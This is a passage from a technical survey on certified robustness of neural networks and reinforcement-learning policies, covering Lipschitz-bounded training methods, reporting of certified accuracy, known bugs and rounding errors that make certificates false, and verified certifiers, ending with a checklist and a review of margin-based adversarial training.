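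On the training levels of Jumper, SortRL scored 9.10 both without an attack and at every attack size up to 40/255. The policy may be that stable, or the attack may have failed to find harmful perturbations. Counting the decisions whose certified margin is large enough for each attack size would help to distinguish these explanations and would require no further training.

### Enlarging the Q-value gap under noise

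Wang and colleagues' method, CAMP, trains policies for randomized smoothing, so its guarantee covers the return rather than each action, under an l2 budget for the whole episode.

CAMP's reference network learns the Q-values from noisy observations, while its separate policy network has two loss terms. The first is a hinge loss on the gap between its two highest outputs:

loss = λ · max(0, η − gap).

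The margin term applies only where the reference network also ranks the policy's top action above the runner-up. The target η is the difference between the largest and smallest Q-values in the current batch. Few states will have a gap that wide between their best two actions, so the term keeps working to widen the gap in nearly every state where it applies.

The second term is the cross-entropy between the softmax probabilities of the two networks. It trains CAMP's policy to match the reference network's probabilities, so if the policy's gap grows far beyond the reference network's, the probabilities stop matching and the second term reduces the gap. SortRL's student copies only the teacher's choice of action, so a larger margin never conflicts with the label.

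For Atari, Wang and colleagues trained the reference network for ten million steps, copied it, and then trained only the copy for another million steps using the new terms. This procedure closely resembles SortRL's teacher-student training.

#### Results

CAMP was compared with ordinary training on noisy observations, and each policy was certified with 10,000 games. The clearest gain was in a version of CartPole with five-frame observations, where CAMP doubled the certified return for attack budgets between 0.2 and 1.0 at a noise level of 0.4. CAMP also improved every certified result in Highway, a driving simulation. The gains in Pong, Freeway and BankHeist were smaller. In attacks on individual Highway games, policies trained on noise alone lost much of their return at budgets of 0.4 and above, while the CAMP policies trained with noise were unaffected.

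Training took about twice as long in most tasks. Pong, for example, took 27.9 GPU-hours instead of 12.7. The weight λ needed little tuning because certified returns in CartPole were mostly stable for values from 0.5 to 16.

The smallest gaps in CartPole show a limit of margin training. Over 10,000 games, the minimum gap was zero for ordinary noisy training and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. Tiny gaps are expected because the controller keeps switching between pushing left and right.

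Smoothing also makes the task harder to learn. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports that smoothed Q-networks were hard to train without a denoiser, a component that removes noise from the observation before the policy uses it. More noise usually made the agents more robust but lowered their reward when there was no attack.

### Bounding the policy without a margin term

A designer can also limit the policy's Lipschitz constant and let ordinary training determine the margin. Barbara and colleagues, whose bounded policy kept a pendulum upright under attack, tried this in Pong with four kinds of layer. They trained these policies directly with PPO, without a teacher. The table gives the smallest average attack size at which each policy lost the game, apparently in steps of the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

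| Policy | Lipschitz limit | Score, no attack | l2 attack needed to win | l-infinity attack needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 20.1 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 20 | −18.7 | – | – |
| AOL | 20 | −9.3 | – | – |
| Cayley | 20 | 20.0 | 129 | 1.36 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 20.2 | 99 | 1.53 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | More than 200 | 2.08 |

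The type of layer mattered far more here than in the image experiments, where most designs had similar accuracy. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. With the slope limited to 20, the steepest slope a search found in the resulting policies was only 6. These policies were much smoother than the limit required and never learned to win. The AOL policies had the same difficulty, but AOL also trains slowly, so they might have improved with more time.

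Sandwich layers did best at tight limits, even though the Cayley policies usually came closer to their permitted slope. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent. Policies with looser limits generally learned faster. PPO draws actions from a softmax, so a limit of 10 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.1 in a 1-Lipschitz network, and a tight limit makes it hard for the policy to give one action a high probability.

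These policies are much better protected against l2 attacks than against l-infinity attacks. The best one lost under l-infinity attacks of size about 2/255, while SortRL kept a perfect score at 5/255. The two papers used different training setups and attacks, but a difference in this direction is expected because Sandwich layers limit the l2 Lipschitz constant and SortNet limits the l-infinity one.

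#### Cloning an expert

Wu and colleagues applied a Lipschitz limit to behavior cloning, in which a network learns from an expert's recorded states and actions. They used 100 expert runs per task. The setup resembles SortRL without the margin term.

Each layer has a trainable limit on its l-infinity norm, and the loss adds

λ · max(0, product of the layer limits − L).

The penalty is zero when the product is below the chosen constant L, so training does not push the network to become smoother than necessary. The comparison included plain cloning and SR²L, a method that trains the policy to respond similarly to nearby observations. The table gives the average reward under the most harmful of three kinds of perturbation: random noise, a trained adversary, and an attack guided by a learned estimate of future reward.

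| Task | Perturbation size | Plain cloning | SR²L | Lipschitz cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 889 | 873 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 0.03 | 1,394 | 1,379 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 2,348 | 2,430 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 186 | 177 | 207 |

Lipschitz cloning was best in all four tasks, and its reward without perturbation was less than 3% below plain cloning's. The first three tasks simulate walking or hopping robots with continuous actions, so they have no action margin. Only CartPole has a finite set of actions, and the improvement there was small. The policy scored 473 without noise, so it still lost more than half of its reward when noise was added.

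The certificate gives no useful guarantee in this CartPole test. For two actions, the paper's formula bounds the total variation distance between the action distributions by 2·L·ε. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2, but this distance can never exceed 1. A Lipschitz bound alone can improve the measured reward without giving the policy margins large enough to certify.

### Recent alternatives

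#### Making Q-values accurate everywhere

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question whether robustness has to reduce reward. They consider environments in which no permitted perturbation makes a state look like one with a different best action. In these environments, the policy that is best without an adversary is also best with one. In their view, ordinary Q-learning fails because it reduces the average error, which can still leave the network badly wrong at the few observations an attacker looks for.

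CAR-DQN trains against an approximation of the largest error near each observation. In RoadRunner it scored 49,456 under a PGD attack, and 76.0% of its decisions were certified (its ACR). That score is higher than SortRL's score without an attack, so part of the advantage must come from playing the game better. SortRL certified a much larger share of its decisions, 99.98% at a perturbation size of 1/255, but a fair comparison would need the same perturbation size and bounding method for both. An earlier version of the CAR-DQN paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), found that CAR-DQN roughly matched its competitors in the other three games. Training with PGD gave weaker results than training with convex relaxation, and in particular did not produce a high certification rate.

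The theory assumes there are no states where a small change in the observation calls for a different action. Li and colleagues argue that such states are extremely rare in complex tasks. That is plausible for video games but less convincing for a controller that switches actions as often as CartPole's.

#### Choosing cautiously at test time

Some methods change how the agent chooses an action instead of enlarging its margin. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes CARRL, a method from 2020. For each action, CARRL computes the lowest Q-value that the network could give anywhere within ε of the observation, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, which could fall to 0.2 and 0.7. An ordinary DQN takes the first action and CARRL takes the second. This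 can protect the agent when the margin is small, but it requires calculating bounds for every decision.

A related method also uses the agent's history to work out which true states are possible, and applies worst-case reasoning both in training and in use. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) suggests that, at least in simple tasks, most of the protection comes from choosing actions cautiously at test time. In a small grid world, cautious learning targets added a smaller gain, and collecting data with the cautious rule while learning ordinary Q-values worked about as well as standard Q-learning.

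#### Which method leads

No method is best on every task, and few of the papers use the same tests. In the published results, CAR-DQN has the highest attacked score in RoadRunner, although SortRL has better evidence at large perturbations such as 15/255. SortRL is the strongest choice in BankHeist, in Freeway above 10/255, and in the two ProcGen games. In Pong, both RADIAL and SortRL keep a perfect score under l-infinity attacks of 5/255, while Sandwich policies have the best results against l2 attacks. CAMP achieves higher certified returns than ordinary noisy training in CartPole and Highway.

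For robots with continuous actions, a Lipschitz limit is the closest equivalent to a margin. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) reports that earlier work on humanoid robots applied such limits mainly to reduce shaky movements. Limits of this kind are seldom used on continuous-action robots for robustness to attacks.

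## Testing a trained model and its certificates

Describing how well a robust network performs takes more than one percentage. The certificates also need checking, because a mistake in the code or the arithmetic can produce a radius that the theorem does not support.

### What to report

Clean accuracy and CRA should be reported together because training can raise either at the expense of the other. CRA also depends heavily on the radius. For CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues list a LipNeXt network with a CRA of 73.2% at an l2 radius of 36/255, compared with 64.0% for a large AOL network. At 108/255, the AOL network has the higher CRA, 49.0% compared with 43.3%. Its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower, so the better choice depends on the expected perturbation size.

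Plotting certified robust accuracy against the radius shows how the certified radii are distributed. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when the radius is zero and falls as the radius grows and fewer inputs are certified. The area under the curve equals the average certified radius if misclassified inputs count as zero. A few very large radii can inflate this average, so it is useful to report the median too.

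True robust accuracy is certain to lie between CRA and empirical robust accuracy only if both use the same norm and radius. In the results of Chiron and colleagues given earlier, CRA is for a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) but the attacks have size 0.5, so the true robust accuracy at either size could lie outside the range between the two figures. If testers try several attacks, they should count an input as robust only if it withstands all of them.

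A wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may mean that the certificates are too small or that the attacks are too weak. A slower verifier can settle some of the inputs that are neither certified nor successfully attacked. Leino and colleagues suggest this as a fallback where a global Lipschitz bound is not enough.

A larger test set makes smaller differences meaningful. A CRA of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point with 10,000 images and about three points with 1,000. Hu and colleagues note that most tests of randomized smoothing use at most 1,000 images. Results also vary between training runs, so Lai and colleagues average three runs in their main comparison.

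For a policy, the corresponding figures are the return without an attack, the return under attack, and the action certification rate (ACR), with the last two measured at the same radius. SortRL's published ACR, however, is for a smaller radius than its main attacks. The share of episodes in which every decision has a certificate is also worth reporting.

### An example with ten images

Suppose a network with an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1 classifies ten test images. The certified radius is the gap between the top two scores, divided by √2. The last column gives the smallest perturbation an attack used to change a correct decision.

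| Image | Prediction | Gap between top two scores | Certified radius | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.20 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 5 | Correct | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 6 | Correct | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 7 | Correct | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 8 | Correct | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
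| 9 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.35 | – |
| 10 | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.07 | – |

Clean accuracy is 80%. Counting the correct images that pass at each radius gives the other figures:

| l2 radius | CRA | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 60% | 70% |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 50% | 60% |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 30% | 50% |

Images 1 to 6 have certificates at 36/255 (about 0.14). Image 8 is not robust at that size, because the attack succeeded at 0.09. Image 7 is undecided because its certificate ends at 0.11 and, although the attack needed 0.20, a better attack might succeed at 0.14.

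The model's prediction for image 9 is wrong but has a certified radius of 0.35. It therefore counts toward the share of decisions with a certificate, which is 70% at 36/255, but not toward CRA. The ACR is likewise the share of a policy's decisions that have a certificate, whether or not those decisions are good.

The median certified radius is 0.34 among the eight correctly classified images. It is 0.27 among all ten if misclassified images are given a radius of zero, so a report should state which convention it uses.

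The gap between the share of predictions certified as robust and the share that withstand attacks varies greatly in practice. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified 95.74% of an MNIST network's predictions at an l2 radius of 0.3, and 97.46% withstood all their attacks. They also certified 46.1% of a CIFAR-10 network's predictions at a radius of 0.141. Murray later attacked that network and changed at least 33.4% of its predictions, so about a fifth were neither certified nor changed. These percentages include both correct and wrong predictions.

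### Published results

The table lists l2-norm results for three designs. BRONet, the block reflector network of Lai and colleagues, is trained here with logit annealing. LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, replaces convolutions with shifts. Both borrow their overall layout from LiResNet, an earlier residual network. "Extra data" means the training set also included images from a generative model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Extra data | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | CRA |
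|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | No | l2, 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | l2, 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | l2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | l2, 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | l2, 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | l2, 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
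| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | l2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | l2, 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | l2, 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | l2, 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | l2, 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | l2, 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
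| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | l2, 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | l2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |

LipNeXt beats a LiResNet by eight points on ImageNet at a radius of 1, but it has about 40 times as many parameters, so the gain does not show how much the design itself contributes. Size clearly helps. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplied its parameters by 16 and raised CRA at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at a radius of 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

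The ImageNet figures for the two radii come from separate LipNeXt networks. Hu and colleagues set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius, so the networks trained for a radius of 1 have much lower clean accuracy. No network in the table has both a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a CRA of 22.4% at a radius of 1. The earlier BRONet results at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 all come from one network.

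Extra data can partly make up for a smaller network. A BRONet with 86 million parameters, trained with two million generated images, has a slightly higher CRA than a LipNeXt with one billion parameters trained without extra data. On the CIFAR datasets, enlarging LipNeXt further without extra data raised clean accuracy but lowered CRA. Hu and colleagues added generated images to counter this problem, known as robust overfitting.

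Even a radius of 1 is small if the perturbation covers the whole image. An ImageNet input usually has 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 color values. An l2 perturbation of size 1 spread evenly over all of them changes each by about two thirds of an 8-bit step. The same radius also allows a single color value to change from its minimum to its maximum.

Results in the l-infinity norm, such as SortNet's, belong in a separate ranking.

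### How a certificate can be false

A network can change its decision within the certified radius if the Lipschitz bound L is too low, if the code applies the formula incorrectly, or if rounding alters the scores.

#### Lipschitz constants that are too low

Power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, so stopping it early can give a Lipschitz constant that is too low. It converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close together. If the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, it may never find that direction.

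Suppose the weight matrix W has singular values of 1 and 0.9, and the vector starts halfway between the two directions. After five steps, the estimate is 0.990. The product of 32 such estimates is 0.72 instead of 1, which makes every certified radius 40% larger than the product bound allows. Some of these radii may still be valid, because the product bound is often too high, but they are not guaranteed to be.

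Another shortcut reshapes a convolution kernel into a matrix and takes the matrix's spectral norm. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, call this value a loose proxy for the norm of the convolution, and it can be much too low. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel on a single channel with every weight equal to 1/3 has a norm of 1 when reshaped, but on a uniform image the convolution adds up nine thirds of the same pixel value and so triples it.

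Approximate orthogonal layers can also exceed their assumed limit of 1. In SOC layers, the error depends on the weights. For a rotation by one radian, the five series terms used in training shrink vectors by 0.6%, which is harmless. For a rotation by three radians, five terms stretch vectors by about 50%, while the twelve terms used after training stretch them by 0.1%. Higher precision does not always help, since Lai and colleagues saw LOT layers lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic.

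#### Errors in a published certifier

Tobler and colleagues examined the published GloRo code of Leino and colleagues and found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

The most serious was a bug in the power iteration. After each step, the code has to rescale the vector to length 1, but to avoid dividing by zero, it divided by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. This makes almost no difference for ordinary weights. But if a layer's only weight is 10⁻⁵, multiplying by W and Wᵀ gives a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰. Rescaling then gives it a length of about 0.09 instead of 1, and every further step shrinks it more. In this example, the code computed a spectral norm of 0.0000094 instead of 0.00001.

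To exploit the bug, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45%. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel, so the network's decisions and its Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same, but the weights in the second-to-last layer eventually become tiny. The GloRo code then reported a CRA of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

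The rescaling caused this error, so running the power iteration for longer would not have fixed it. The result was also implausible, since networks trained specifically for certification had reached a CRA of only 50% to 63% on MNIST at that radius.

The second bug was that, when finding the strongest competitor, the code excluded every class tied for the top score, not just the predicted class. If all the scores were equal, no competitor remained and the code certified the input at any radius. The true radius of such an input is zero, because it lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for networks trained on three image datasets.

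The third weakness was rounding in the certifier. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent at full precision, the computed Lipschitz constant rounded to zero, which gives every input an unlimited certified radius.

These bugs occur only with unusual weights or inputs, so they matter most when a model comes from an untrusted source or an attacker can choose its inputs. On normally trained networks, the GloRo code's CRA was within 0.22 points of the verified figure on all three datasets. The bugs are therefore unlikely to have changed the published GloRo results by much.

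Attacking the certified inputs is a good test for large errors, because one successful attack within a certified radius disproves the certificate. In the ten-image example, if the computed L were half the true value, the certified radii would double and the attacks would contradict all eight certificates on correctly classified images. If L were only 20% too low, the attacks would contradict only the certificate for image 3. Passing this test therefore does not prove that the certificates are valid.

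#### Rounding inside the network

Even a certifier that calculates exactly can be wrong about a network that runs on ordinary hardware, because floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Two almost identical inputs can round to different values, so their scores can differ by a small fixed amount however close the inputs are. Strictly speaking, a network in floating-point arithmetic therefore has no Lipschitz constant.

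Murray tested whether this matters for the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified. In float32, the usual 32-bit format, false certificates appeared only at radii between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, they appeared at radii from 0.0004 to 0.009. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for any of the float32 networks at the standard radii of 0.14 to 0.3.

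An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the final layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, and added constants do not affect the Lipschitz constant. But near one million, neighboring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail that separates the classes.

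The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the exact-arithmetic certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found that 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. The search may have missed others, so these are minimum figures.

### Making certificates sound

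#### Upper bounds by Gram iteration

Gram iteration avoids the main weakness of power iteration by approaching the spectral norm from above. It starts with the weight matrix, G₁ = W, and repeatedly computes

G_{t+1} = G_tᵀ · G_t.

Each step squares all the singular values, so the largest soon dominates the rest. The method then takes the Frobenius norm of G_t, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it cannot be smaller than the largest one. Undoing the squaring gives

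spectral norm of W ≤ ‖G_t‖_F^(1/2^(t−1)).

For the matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.9, the bound starts at 1.345. It falls to 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001 over the first four steps, and to 1.00002 after the fifth. Stopping early therefore makes the certified radii smaller than necessary but still valid.

In Delattre and colleagues' experiments, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices. The matrix entries also grow or shrink very quickly, so the code has to rescale each matrix and, at the end, undo the rescaling exactly.

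For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues use the Fourier transform to get one small matrix per frequency, apply Gram iteration to each matrix, and take the largest result. This bound applies to images that wrap around at the edges, so a network that pads its images with zeros needs a bound that covers zero padding.

#### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a mathematical specification. The specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output at a radius, no change to the input within that radius can alter the decision. The check covers the program itself, whereas an ordinary proof covers only the formula the program is supposed to implement.

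The certifier first computes a Lipschitz bound for every pair of classes. It uses the last layer's weight vectors, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did, and Gram iteration for the earlier layers. It stores these bounds and then checks each output against them, which takes about eight milliseconds.

The program does all its arithmetic in exact fractions. To keep these from growing too long, it cuts the entries off after 16 decimal places at each Gram step and adds a bound on the resulting error. For square roots, it repeatedly replaces an estimate r of √x with (r + x/r)/2. If the first estimate is too high, all later ones stay at or above the true root. For √2, starting from 2, the next three estimates are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422.

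On the MNIST network, the certifier computed its bounds in 17 minutes and certified 95.74% of predictions at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified GloRo code. On CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took 19 hours, and the CRA at a radius of 0.141 was 35.95%. The CRA was low mainly because the network's clean accuracy was only 57.7%.

The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its proof assumes a few standard facts about matrix norms. It also assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, a limitation that Murray's later work addresses.

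#### Allowing for rounding

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds an allowance for rounding. For each competing class, the new check requires

margin > L·ε + E₀ + E_ε,

where L is the constant for that pair of classes. E₀ limits how far rounding can move the margin at the observed input, and E_ε does the same for every input within ε of it. The check needs both terms because the computed margin may be too high at the original input and too low at the perturbed one.

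For example, suppose the margin is 0.50, L is 1.4 and ε is 0.3. The Lipschitz term is 0.42, which leaves 0.08 for rounding error. The input passes if E₀ and E_ε are 0.03 and 0.04, but not if both are 0.05.

The method calculates these limits layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error from earlier layers and adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The limits hold for any order in which the hardware adds up products, which matters because the order varies between processors. The calculation also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

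The table gives the effect on CRA for four float32 networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used measurements from those runs to tighten the limits.

| Dataset | l2 radius | CRA, exact arithmetic assumed | CRA, rounding included | CRA, rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
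| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have more values, which makes the input vectors longer and the rounding errors larger. The certified radius is also smaller.

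The new check rejected every false certificate found in the earlier experiments. It runs the large matrix products in Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on their rounding error, which cut the time for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the Python program that performs the check has no formal proof.

The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a concern for very large networks such as LipNeXt, which is trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than the one Murray tested. The LipNeXt certificates use the formula for exact arithmetic. They may still be correct, and running the trained network in float32 would greatly reduce the rounding error, but no proof yet accounts for rounding in networks of this kind.

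### A checklist

1. State the norm, the radius, the scale of the inputs and any extra training data. If the software rescales the inputs, include that step in the Lipschitz constant.

2. Compute L from the final weights, in the form in which the deployed network uses them. Bound each layer from above, for example with Gram iteration, even if the layer is supposed to be orthogonal. Include activation and pooling layers.

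3. Use 64-bit arithmetic for this calculation, and round the result up by at least the possible error. If a false certificate would be dangerous, use a formally verified program.

4. Try the certifier on cases with known answers. An input with tied top scores must not get a certificate. Halving the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and doubling the next layer's weights should leave the radii unchanged, even after many repetitions.

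5. Attack the certified inputs at their certified radii. If any attack succeeds, confirm the size of the perturbation in higher precision, then look for the error before reporting any results.

6. Compare the CRA with published figures for the same dataset, norm and radius. Treat an unusually high value as a possible bug.

7. Include rounding error for the number format of the deployed network. If no such bound is available, say that the certificates assume exact arithmetic, and avoid 16-bit formats where possible.

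8. Report clean accuracy, CRA and empirical robust accuracy at several radii, together with the median certified radius and the number of test inputs. Make clear whether the figures for different radii come from the same network.

9. For a policy, give the return and the ACR at each attack size, the number of episodes, and the share of episodes in which every decision had a certificate.

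## When a large margin does not protect

A certified radius covers only input changes below a stated size in a stated norm, and it requires a proven Lipschitz constant. Several well-known methods were designed to produce large margins without such a constant, and most were less robust in later tests than the first results had suggested.

### Margins without a Lipschitz bound

Fazlyab and colleagues point out that a small change to the input can erase a large gap between scores if the scores vary rapidly near the decision boundary. Without a Lipschitz bound, researchers had to rely on attacks both to train their networks and to test them.

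#### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, tried to enlarge the distance to the decision boundary directly. For each correctly classified training input, their method looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the decision, then lowers the loss at that point. They prove that a suitable step of this kind moves the boundary further away. The method aims to minimize

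loss = max(0, d_max − d(x)),

where d(x) is the robust radius of the input x and d_max is the largest radius worth training for. Misclassified inputs get an ordinary classification loss instead.

The proof requires the shortest perturbation, which nobody can compute for a large network. MMA approximates it by running a PGD attack and then searching along the direction that PGD found. This approximation can overestimate d(x) but never underestimate it. If PGD misses the nearest part of the boundary, training pushes back a more distant part and may leave the nearest one in place.

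Ding and colleagues reported that MMA matched the best adversarially trained networks without careful tuning of the perturbation size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested MMA with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with l-infinity perturbations of size 8/255, its accuracy under attack fell from the reported 47.2% to 41.4%, while a standard adversarially trained network kept 44.0% in the same test. For l2 perturbations of size 0.5, MMA's accuracy barely changed, from 66.2% to 66.1%. MMA does produce robust networks, but the original attacks overestimated their robustness in the l-infinity norm.

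Most of the difference came from targeting specific classes. One attack left 50.3% of images correctly classified when it accepted any wrong class, but only 41.7% when it tried each of the nine wrong classes in turn. An attack that follows the current runner-up can get stuck even when it could have reached another wrong class.

#### Giving more weight to inputs near the boundary

Two later methods kept the usual perturbation size but changed how much each training input counts. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which counts the PGD steps needed to change the decision. Inputs that resist for many steps get very little weight. The weight is

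w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5·(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

where κ is the number of steps needed, K is the maximum number, and λ is a setting. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weight is 0.5 for an input that fails after five steps and about 0.00005 for one that needs all ten.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, objected that the step count takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. Their method, MAIL, bases each input's weight on the softmax probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class, measured on the attacked input. With their settings for plain adversarial training, the weight before normalization is 0.5 when this gap is −0.5, 0.007 when it is zero, and 0.00005 when it is 0.5. An input therefore loses nearly all its influence on training once the model classifies it correctly under attack,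 even by a small margin.

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) reran these methods under a common setup in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 18-layer networks under l-infinity attacks of size 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy.

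| Method | PGD, tested by Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack, tested by Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack, tested by Kanai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.9% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| GAIRAT | 54.8% | 33.4% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 55.3% | 44.2% | 39.6% |
| MMA | – | – | 37.2% |
| TRADES | 52.7% | 48.1% | 48.8% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 53.7% | 50.6% | – |

Under PGD, GAIRAT and MAIL appeared to be about six points better than ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, both were worse.

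Kanai and colleagues examined the output margins of the attacked training images to find the reason. After ordinary adversarial training, the margins formed two groups, one near zero and one well above it. After training with MMA, GAIRAT or MAIL, nearly all were close to zero. These methods had shrunk the large margins without enlarging the small ones.

MAIL combined with TRADES did better, probably because its weights vary much less between inputs. An input with a probability gap of −0.5 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with a gap of 0.5, whereas in plain MAIL the ratio is about 11,000. The combined loss also includes an unweighted cross-entropy term for the original images.

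#### How the scale of the scores misleads an attack

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the GAIRAT network's scores by 10 before computing the cross-entropy for the PGD attack. This scaling leaves every decision of the network unchanged, but it lowered accuracy under attack from 53.8% to 43.9%.

The original result has been attributed to gradient masking, where the gradient gives the attacker poor directions even though harmful perturbations exist. Small scores can cause this. Suppose the correct class has a score of 0.3, the runner-up 0.2, and eight other classes 0. The softmax probabilities are then almost equal, so only 13% of the attack's upward push on competing scores goes to the runner-up. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises that share to 48%, and the attack concentrates on the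 runner-up, the easiest class to reach.

The same multiplication weakened the attack on an ordinary adversarially trained network, raising its accuracy under attack from 46.7% to 52.6%. No single scale suits every network, so a tester who uses cross-entropy has to try several.

Very large scores cause a different problem, because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the margin grows. With two classes and a margin of 110, the gradient computed in 32-bit arithmetic is exactly zero. PGD can follow the signs of tiny gradient components, but it has no direction to follow when the gradient is zero. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.7% accuracy under an improved form of PGD with cross-entropy but only 40.2% under AutoAttack.

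Their remedy is an attack objective that ignores scale. For a correctly classified input it is

−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

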